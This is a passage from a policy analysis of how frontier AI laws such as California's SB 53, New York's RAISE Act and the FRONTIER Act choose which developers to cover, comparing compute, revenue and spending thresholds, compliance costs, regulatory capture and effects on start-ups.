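Ball and Ramakrishnan call their approach entity-based regulation. Their sample statute would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Only work on models that learn from broad data and are meant to match or surpass typical human thinking across a wide range of tasks would count, so a company could spend any amount on pure speech recognition without being covered. The $1 billion threshold is an illustration, and legislators could choose to count only spending on computing.

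Their case against applying a legal threshold to each model begins with OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which reason at length before they answer. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took less compute than SB 1047's threshold. A law with that threshold would have missed o1-mini, while a law that covered OpenAI as a company would have applied to it.

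They also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after release, the total might have to include all the compute its users consume. If a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design and then trains a smaller model using that design, legislators would have to decide whether the smaller model is also covered, and different states could decide differently.

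The main argument is that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method from a developer with poor security and use it to build its own powerful models. An employee the company failed to vet might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might own two models, one a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and the other much weaker but trained on non-public data about biological threats. Neither would be very dangerous alone, but they might be if they worked together.

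Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks rather than to drug companies. American regulators assess drugs individually because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes it riskier. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole institution. A widely used AI system resembles the financial product because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it, and the developer has to keep watching for them.

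Such a law would also change what companies report. SB 53 requires a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model, so a developer must decide when an altered model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add substantial risk, whatever the company called it.

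Much of this argument concerns what regulated companies must do rather than which companies are regulated. A legislature could use a compute threshold to choose the companies and then regulate their conduct as a whole, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept as a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 partly takes this approach. It requires large developers to describe their security and internal governance, but their safety frameworks have to cover only their frontier models, so a small model like o1-mini could still be left out.

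To protect small companies, they would set the threshold high. A start-up whose total spending is $2 million a year would be at 0.2% of a $1 billion threshold. They expect a high threshold to reduce pressure towards market concentration and save time for regulators, few of whom have technical expertise. They also think legislators would need to revise it less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

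That is true of the companies but not of what they can build. At the H100 price used earlier, half the proposed threshold, or $500 million, buys a training run of about 3.6 × 10^26 operations. If compute per dollar improves by a factor of 1.65 a year, the same money will buy 2.7 × 10^27 operations in four years, more than five times the largest run of known size today. A company could do one such run every year without being covered by the law.

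*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal bill, uses a lower figure of $1 billion over 36 months. The draft counts affiliates' spending so that a company can't get under the figure by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but it treats 25 percent of the votes as control. If a venture fund holds a quarter of the votes in both a frontier laboratory and the speech-to-text start-up, the draft, read literally, puts the two under common control and adds the laboratory's spending to the start-up's. The start-up could probably comply with a short document explaining why its model poses no catastrophic risk, but it would no longer be exempt. Defining control as a majority of the votes would fix most such cases.

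### A revenue threshold

Appenzeller and Perault object to thresholds based on training costs because AI start-ups can spend as much as large companies long before they resemble them in any other way. Counting only the final training run could greatly understate the cost of developing a model, since they estimate that up to 90 percent of it comes earlier, in experiments, data and failed attempts. But a law that counts all of these costs would cover many more start-ups.

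In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a later conversation between the two, Appenzeller describes a typical company as perhaps seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. The company may spend much of its investors' money on computing, and some of a16z's start-ups spent $100 million on training within their first year. Writing an impact report would slow such a small team considerably, whereas Google or Meta could give the job to their lawyers.

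Two problems with cost thresholds also come up in the conversation. Some proposals add up a company's training costs without a time limit, so a start-up that spends $10 million a year would reach a $100 million threshold after ten years without ever being large. Two companies that have each spent $55 million would cross it by merging. Ball's draft counts only the last 36 months, which solves the first problem but not the second.

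On this view, revenue shows that a company has a product people want and money to spend on compliance. Appenzeller thinks a company earning $500 million a year usually already has lawyers and accountants. A revenue threshold also goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. At 3 percent annual inflation, the real value of $500 million would take 23 years to halve, while the cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold halves in about 17 months at the rate assumed earlier.

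A revenue threshold can still be too low or too high. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal that set it at $5 million, which many start-ups exceed. They prefer a Texas proposal of $100 billion. When they wrote, in May 2025, that threshold would have covered Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would have been little use in a law about frontier models.

They are less convincing about SB 53. a16z gives the example of a company with only tens of employees that reached annualised revenue of $500 million after about 15 months of sales, and argues that California's law would put it in the same category as Google. That would be true only if the company had also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which is not part of the example. The law also counts revenue from the previous calendar year, not the current annualised rate. If sales had grown steadily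 from zero, the company would have taken in only about $310 million over the 15 months.

a16z has a financial interest in this argument, because it invests in such start-ups and Appenzeller attends their board meetings. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an interview, Perault says that the firm's funds last ten years, so it needs people to go on trusting AI products and does not want to abolish all regulation. But he also calls a rule that applies to only a handful of companies "the thing we fear most", because he thinks it would entrench a concentrated market. Ball has a possible interest too. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) identifies him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, although his own proposal would cover OpenAI.

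Perault's fear explains why reassurances about small companies below the frontier do not satisfy a16z. a16z wants its start-ups to be able to compete at the frontier. Under a compute threshold, a newcomer at the frontier has duties from its first large model, while a revenue threshold would exempt it until it had succeeded commercially.

### What size does not reveal

A developer can train a dangerous model long before earning any revenue. Suppose a laboratory finishes a frontier model in January 2027, starts selling it a year later and takes in $600 million during 2028. Under California's revenue test, the heavier duties would begin in January 2029, two years after the model was finished. In the meantime, thieves could copy the model, or the laboratory could lose control of it. A spending test would apply sooner, because the laboratory has to pay for its chips before it can train anything.

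Revenue is an especially poor measure of companies that give their models away. An open-weight developer may earn almost nothing from a model that millions of people download, and it cannot withdraw the model once they have it.

The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 considered four kinds of threshold, based on the developer's size, the cost of the model, the model's properties or its effect on the public. They advised against generic measures of the developer. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential and potentially risky model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were fairly small by measures such as headcount. Generic measures would also cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. For example, a retailer with $20 billion in annual sales and a speech tool for its warehouses would have 40 times the revenue set by California's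 threshold.

This is a strong objection to using headcount or revenue alone. It has less force against Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI. The retailer would spend little on that, while the leading laboratories spend billions. DeepSeek isn't a good argument for preferring compute either, because its R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, a twenty-fifth of the American threshold, and so would also have escaped regulation under that threshold.

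In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of LawAI agree that compute combined with other measures is better than a developer-level test. They judge a measure partly by how closely it follows risk, how hard it is to evade, how easily a company can tell whether the law applies, and how well it keeps up with change. They rate compute well on all but the last. Revenue is easy for a company to check and stays meaningful for decades, but it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. They also recommend that the law include exemptions and lighter duties for small companies, instead of trying to solve every problem by moving the threshold.

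### How American lawmakers came to combine tests

SB 53 relied on compute alone until July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the threshold was $500 million. The committee lists that increase among the changes legislators made to answer opponents. Legislators also dropped the audit requirement and required a shorter report from developers that met only the compute test.

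The July text also required a proposal to the legislature if the attorney general concluded that poorer developers could create substantial catastrophic risk. The attorney general could not have added those developers to the regulated group without a new law. The final act instead relies on the Department of Technology's annual advice about the act's definitions.

New York's legislature made a similar choice. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the March 2026 amendments removed the $100 million condition on computing costs and the original act's coverage of distilled models. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act set its upper tier at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The later FRONTIER Act lowered the revenue figure and added a spending condition.

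In a combined test, the compute condition identifies models that might be dangerous, and the size condition identifies companies that can afford the duties. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that projection is right, the compute condition will exclude fewer and fewer developers, and small ones will increasingly depend on the size condition for protection.

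A law's coverage also depends on how it combines its conditions. If a company has to meet all of them, each new condition can only shrink the group that the law covers. The FRONTIER Act works this way, so its spending condition does not bring in a wealthy laboratory without revenue. Anthropic's framework requires a company to pass the compute threshold and either the revenue or the spending threshold, so it would cover that laboratory.

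### Four companies under each test

Four hypothetical companies illustrate the effects. One is a laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors. Another is a bank whose AI spending goes almost entirely to detecting fraud and scoring loans.

| Company | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text start-up | 2.4 × 10^22 | $1 million | Under $2 million |
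| Laboratory with no sales | 1.4 × 10^26 | $0 | $1.2 billion |
| Large bank | 10^23 | $60 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Established frontier developer | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion |

A law meant to cover only companies that have trained a frontier model should include the laboratory and the established developer and leave out the start-up and the bank. The tests below use thresholds of 10^26 operations, $500 million in annual revenue and $1 billion in annual spending.

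| Test | Start-up | Laboratory | Bank | Established developer | Error and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Covered | None at today's prices |
| Revenue only | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Safety: no oversight of the laboratory. Competition: needless paperwork for the bank |
| Spending on general-purpose AI only | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Covered | None among these four |
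| Spending on any AI only | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered | Competition: needless paperwork for the bank |
| Compute and revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Safety: lighter or no duties for the laboratory |
| Compute, revenue and spending | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Safety: lighter or no duties for the laboratory |
| Compute, and either revenue or spending | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Covered | None among these four |

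Leaving out the laboratory is the more serious mistake. In California it would have only the basic duties, and would not need a safety framework or face civil penalties. The exemption would do little for competition, since a $1 million audit would cost the laboratory less than a thousandth of what it spends on AI in a year. Appenzeller is as concerned about staff as about money, but a company with that budget can hire someone to handle compliance.

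Covering the bank would cost it little relative to its revenue and would cost other AI companies nothing. But coverage might delay useful projects, and the regulator would waste time on the bank. More than a thousand American companies have over $500 million in revenue, and most would have no frontier model to describe in their reports.

The definition of spending can change the result. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts development spending on any kind of AI. The bank would spend about $4.5 billion over the bill's 36-month period, enough to meet the spending test. It would also meet the revenue test, so only the compute threshold would keep it out of the large developer tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's narrower definition would exclude the bank without a compute test.

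A test based on compute alone does well in this comparison because 10^26 operations are still expensive. In six years, at the rate assumed earlier, they would cost about $7 million. The bank might then use that much compute to train a general assistant for its own staff, and the start-up, if its revenue had grown to $30 million, might do so to train a model for its meeting software. A compute test would cover both companies. Under California's combined test, the bank would face the heavier duties but the start-up would not. Anthropic's framework would probably exempt both, because it counts only revenue from AI and the bank sells no AI.

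Whether they should be exempt depends on what their models can do. If methods keep improving as fast as assumed earlier, then six years from now a training run of 10^26 operations will produce a model that would take about 7 × 10^28 operations to train today, more than a hundred times the largest run of known size. Owning such a model would not make the start-up richer, so a test based on company size would still exempt it.

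Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large companies may not be enough once dangerous capabilities spread this widely, and that they have no "very good answer". If only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier had models with these capabilities, a second law with a lower size threshold might cover them. Otherwise, governments might consider strict controls on using or possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

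## New developers at the frontier and companies that build on its models

Frontier regulation can burden a company below every threshold in two ways. If the company hopes to train a frontier model one day, complying with the duties above the thresholds will add to the cost. If it builds its product on another company's frontier model, it suffers when regulation makes that model late, more expensive or available only to selected customers. The premise that regulation does not burden companies below the thresholds holds only if both effects are small.

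### How frontier rules might protect incumbents

In 2023, when the leading proposal was to license frontier developers, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology, that licensing would leave the most capable models in the hands of a few companies. Thousands of products would then depend on the same models. An attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit every product built on it, and a job applicant could be rejected by every employer because they all used the same software. The licensed companies would also gain political influence, since they could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

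Narayanan and Kapoor also thought licensing would be impossible to enforce because training was getting so cheap. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-weight language models, had cost less than $1 million to train on 384 A100 chips over 60 days. But at half their maximum speed, those chips would perform about 3 × 10^23 operations in that time, roughly 1/300 of the American threshold. The example is therefore evidence against licensing every capable model, but only weak evidence against licensing frontier models alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but expected it to gain a few years at most.

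Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied to the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will do no harm, so a regulator that insists on safety will end up allowing the public to use models only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The developer's own staff would keep full access. They could study and modify the model and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead over everyone else would grow. A licensing board would then decide who else could join them, which would make it an obvious target for lobbying.

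Developers of closed models already keep the parameters to themselves, so much of the advantage Howard describes exists without any law. A licence would make it harder for a rival to catch up. Even some supporters of licensing worried about this. Senator Josh Hawley told Axios that he did not want a "hugely onerous regime that only the major corporate players can comply with". Microsoft proposed licences only for a small number of highly capable models, with compute as the initial test.

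An essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain why a company might welcome rules that cost it money. Baptists supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors. In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and established developers the bootleggers. The campaigners and some of the companies may be sincere, but the resulting law can still burden small rivals most.

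According to the essay, intense competition gives incumbents good reason to seek protection. The technological lead has alternated between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices for AI models of a given quality have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023.

But this strategy works only if the rival bears the cost. In California, an established developer has the full set of duties, while a newcomer with less than $500 million in revenue has only the basic ones, so the law raises the established developer's costs more. R Street's argument fits the EU's AI Act better, because the Act has no size tier. It fits licensing best, since established developers might already have their licences when a newcomer applied.

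### Research on regulatory capture

Economists speak of regulatory capture when an industry comes to dominate the public bodies meant to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, quotes George Stigler's classic claim that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more broadly, as occurring when a policy harms the public interest and results from industry influence through particular channels. Capture can therefore include successful lobbying to gut a safety law, as well as lobbying for a licensing requirement that keeps rivals out.

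Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They asked what captured AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to bring it about. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, such as steering officials towards some risks and away from others. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

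Most worried about having rules that were too weak, or none at all. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of them said that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory defences because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, as Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* refers to annualised revenues in the tens of billions of dollars. Another said that the idea of a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

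The choice of interviewees probably affected these results. Wei and colleagues excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and their list of participants includes no start-up founders or venture investors. The study is therefore weak evidence of what small companies experienced, though it is good evidence of what policy experts feared in early 2024.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, also found more signs of companies resisting regulation than of companies seeking it. They searched 100 news articles for 27 ways in which companies can capture policy and found 249 instances. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. They counted what journalists reported and did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They also mention that Andreessen Horowitz, a leading investor in start-ups,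 and Greg Brockman, the president of the incumbent OpenAI, both helped to form a political fund to promote industry-friendly policies.

Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) expresses more concern about safety rules themselves. According to the abstract reproduced by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and that powerful organisations could use the rules to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the paper for three features that make the industry vulnerable to capture: it changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These are good reasons for caution about any AI law, but they don't show that a particular law favours incumbents.

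People who fear regulatory capture can disagree about which policies are evidence of it. One of Wei's interviewees described companies' efforts to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act as an attempt to weaken the law. An investor who thinks thresholds are too low would see the same change as a way to protect start-ups. New developers also have lobbyists, such as Cédric O, a former French digital affairs minister who became a shareholder in and adviser to the start-up Mistral. He pushed for an exemption that would have spared the company from duties under the Act.

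A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may support regulation because they want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. This is plausible because the state laws passed so far mostly require what the leading companies already do. How much such laws hurt a newcomer depends on what those practices cost.

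### Compliance costs beside the cost of training

Supporters expect the cost of compliance to be trivial. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a developer with enough computing power to cross a high threshold will usually have enough money to comply, so compliance would add only a small fraction to its development costs.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs. The Future Society, a nonprofit that favoured stricter rules, examined the European Parliament's draft of the Act, which was tougher on general-purpose models than the other versions then under negotiation. It assumed that testing a model trained with 10^24 operations would take five extra full-time staff three months, which would cost €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. An outside evaluation would add about €101,000,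 and documentation and a quality management system would add €360,000. Larger models would need longer tests and more expensive evaluations, but the cost of paperwork would stay the same.

The Future Society compared these sums with the investment needed to build each model, including buying the chips. A company that rents chips for a single run spends far less. The last column of the table compares the sums with the cost of renting, using the H100 rental price given earlier and treating one euro as one dollar.

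| Training compute | Estimated compliance cost | Share of total investment | Share of chip rental for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €824,000 | 1.34% | 59% |
| 10^25 | €981,000 | 0.42% | 7% |
| 10^26 | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 1% |

At the American threshold, compliance is cheap by either measure of a model's cost. At 10^24 operations, whether it is cheap depends almost entirely on which measure the company uses. The Future Society recommended binding rules at that level "with great confidence" that they would not hinder innovation. That confidence seems excessive in the case of a start-up that rents its chips and could train such a model for about $1.4 million.

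Renting chips for the final run is only part of the expense. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 10 percent went into the final training runs of released models. If a newcomer spent its money in the same proportions, a run of 10^25 operations would be part of a $140 million programme, and compliance would be 0.7 percent of that. But a newcomer can save much of this spending by learning from what the leaders have already tried, which would make a fixed compliance cost a larger share of its total.

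Rinehart (2025), a critic of New York's RAISE Act, reached similar figures in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* by having several leading language models read the bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000, at most 0.4 percent of the cost of renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations.

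Estimates from language models are rough, and Rinehart takes their wide spread as a sign of how unpredictable the cost is. Rinehart also used an earlier version of the bill that required regular outside audits, which New York's final law does not require. Still, Rinehart opposed the bill and The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and neither estimated a first-year cost much above $1 million for a frontier model. In another article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) warned that AI regulation could cost billions of dollars across the economy. That total depends on how many companies a law covers, and frontier laws cover very few.

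The cost of competing at the frontier is rising much faster than these compliance costs are likely to. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it spends more than The Future Society's highest estimate of compliance costs every twenty minutes.

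The Future Society did not include a separate cost for protecting a model's parameters from theft, which the EU now requires for models with systemic risk, and adding one could change the comparison. If adequate security cost $20 million a year, that would be 1.7 percent of spending for the laboratory with no sales and $1.2 billion in annual AI spending. A company that rented chips for a single training run of 10^25 operations would spend more on security than on training. Such a company would want some protection for its investment anyway, so only part of the $20 million would be a cost of regulation.

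### Fines, delays and audits

Investors in a young company have to allow for fines for honest mistakes. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with little revenue faces a maximum fine of €15 million, about the cost of renting chips for a training run of 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act's general penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day would also apply to the smallest frontier developer. If a violation lasted 30 days, the maximum would be $30 million, more than a fifth of the cost of renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations. A newcomer might not survive a fine that Google could easily pay.

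The state laws avoid much of this problem by reserving their civil penalties for large developers. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that New York also cut its maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. An earlier version of the bill had set fines as a percentage of computing costs, at 5 percent for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, according to Rinehart. Legislators who want to protect newcomers could return to a percentage, since it keeps the fine in proportion to the project.

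Waiting for a licence can cost a developer much more than the paperwork. Even at the cheaper H100 price, a month's delay to a three-month run of 10^26 operations would waste about $46 million in idle chips, more than thirty times what The Future Society expected the developer to spend on compliance. An incumbent could use the chips to serve its existing customers in the meantime, but a newcomer may have no customers. Narayanan, Kapoor and Howard therefore have a strong argument against slow licensing, but it does not apply to California's law, which lets a developer start training without permission.

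Reporting duties can still strain a small team. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident depends on the developer's "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. A laboratory with a few dozen employees would need someone who could recognise and report an incident even over a holiday weekend. This is inconvenient, but it would hardly deter a company that can raise the money for a frontier model.

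Audits cost more, but neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act requires them for developers in the lowest tier. A newcomer that outgrew that tier could afford the fee but might have more trouble finding an auditor, because established developers may already have hired the few qualified people.

AI itself may reduce some of these costs. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run safety tests, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. Newcomers would gain most, since incumbents already employ people to do this work. An independent auditor's judgement is harder to automate, because an audit's value depends on someone outside the company being responsible for it.

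The cost of complying with reporting and audit rules at 10^26 operations is therefore too small to decide whether a company enters the frontier. That could change as computing gets cheaper. If the chip rental for a training run of that size falls to $7 million in six years, as in the earlier projection, a compliance cost of $1.4 million would add 20 percent to the rental cost. A size tier would protect small companies from most of that increase.

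### How the rules reach downstream companies

Developers may pass their compliance costs on to customers. For an established developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, even $10 million a year in compliance costs is 0.05 percent of revenue. If the developer passed on the full cost, a start-up that spends $200,000 a year on access to the model would pay $100 more. Prices could rise much more if regulation kept a competing developer out of the market. In Schmalensee's simple market, a compliance cost that reduced the number of newcomers from two to one raised the price by a third.

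Regulation could also reduce the supply of open-weight models, which give downstream companies an alternative to paying the large developers' prices. A developer can add safeguards to a model offered through its own service, or withdraw it, but can no longer do so once it has published the parameters. A strict duty to prevent misuse would therefore give developers a reason to keep their models closed. During the 2023 debate over licensing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes open models, told Axios that he was hesitant about "a line in the sand" that let a handful of firms continue cutting-edge research and shut out other developers.

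The laws that passed are milder, and developers have kept publishing open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, though most of these models are probably below the state laws' compute threshold. A licensing system with a lower threshold could have a much greater effect. The transcription company could still use one of the many small speech models, but a company that fine-tunes a large general model would have fewer to choose from.

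Start-up founders have a different complaint, that large companies may get new models first. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* reports on a June 2026 discussion sponsored by the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups. Mehdi Jamei, the chief executive of the start-up Veris AI, asked for access to new models before their public release. Dmitri Mirakyan, a co-founder of Creed, said he saw many attempts to use regulation to raise the barrier to entry.

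Early access to a model can be a considerable advantage. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a security start-up outside the programme had to wait about five months for an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic chose to impose that restriction, but if a government ordered staged releases, it would have to decide who got access first, and large companies with important software would be the obvious candidates. The government could reserve some places for small companies that pass a security check, though every additional user makes a leak more likely.

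### When duties on developers help their customers

Frontier rules can also save downstream companies work. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study how safety rules divide the work between a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its model. The developer first decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety, and the specialist then adds its own investment. Each pays for its own work, and they share the revenue from the finished product. Regulation sets a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product or both.

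As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that without regulation the developer brings the model to a safety level of 3 and the specialist, a smaller company, raises it to 5. A new law then requires finished products to reach 4.5. The developer knows that the specialist must now reach 4.5 whatever the developer does, so it stops at 1. The specialist has to add 3.5 instead of 2 and has no reason to go beyond the minimum, so the product ends up less safe than before the law.

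Laufer and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, some weak rule will backfire like this if both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. A rule that sets a minimum only for the developer cannot backfire this way. If the law sets suitable minimums for both companies, safety can improve and both can earn more, because each can count on the other to do its share.

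The model is theoretical, and its authors warn against reading it as a description of current policy. It also treats safety as a single quantity, whereas SB 53 requires disclosure about catastrophic risks and sets no minimum level of safety. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that a small company is always better off when the law doesn't regulate developers. If legislators still want safe products, they may place the whole duty of ensuring safety on the company that sells them. Some experts in Wei's study reported that AI companies were lobbying for fewer requirements for developers and more for the businesses that use their models.

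Complying with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk products, such as software that ranks job applicants, could cost a small or medium-sized developer as much as €319,000 at first and €150,000 in each later year, according to a European Commission estimate cited by DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give downstream companies the information they need to use the models properly. If that information cut the initial cost by a tenth, the developer would save up to about €32,000. A company that only transcribes speech would save much less because it has few such duties.

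### Releases since the laws took effect

The best evidence on whether regulation delays models comes from a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, which compared releases in the United States, the EU and Britain. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that developers delayed or withheld 11 percent of the study's 375 language models in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, according to Euronews (2026). Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its models, 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in Britain.

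Where regulation caused delays, it was mostly data protection law, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The British figures support this conclusion, because Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but never adopted the AI Act, and developers still delayed or withheld models there. Some delays would also have mattered little to downstream companies. For instance, Anthropic launched its web app for Claude 3 Opus 71 days late in the EU, but a company building a product on the model would normally use the programming interface.

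GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no model in the first five months of 2026 that was released publicly elsewhere but delayed in or withheld from the EU or Britain. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. Developers did restrict several models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, to selected users everywhere. American export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its publicly available model Fable. GovAI concluded that US national security policy might now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation.

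This is encouraging for supporters of frontier rules, but the period is short and ends before the Commission gained its power to fine. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, so their costs cannot yet be measured. A new frontier laboratory also takes years to build, and a founder who gave up the idea because of the law would not appear in the release data.

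There is even less evidence that frontier laws have burdened start-ups. At the discussion Axios reported, Josh Schwartz, the chief executive of Phaselaw, made the most specific complaint about compliance, saying that obeying every applicable privacy law was nearly impossible. Other speakers objected to the patchwork of state rules and to unequal access, but in the remarks Axios published, no one mentioned a cost that a frontier law had imposed on a start-up.
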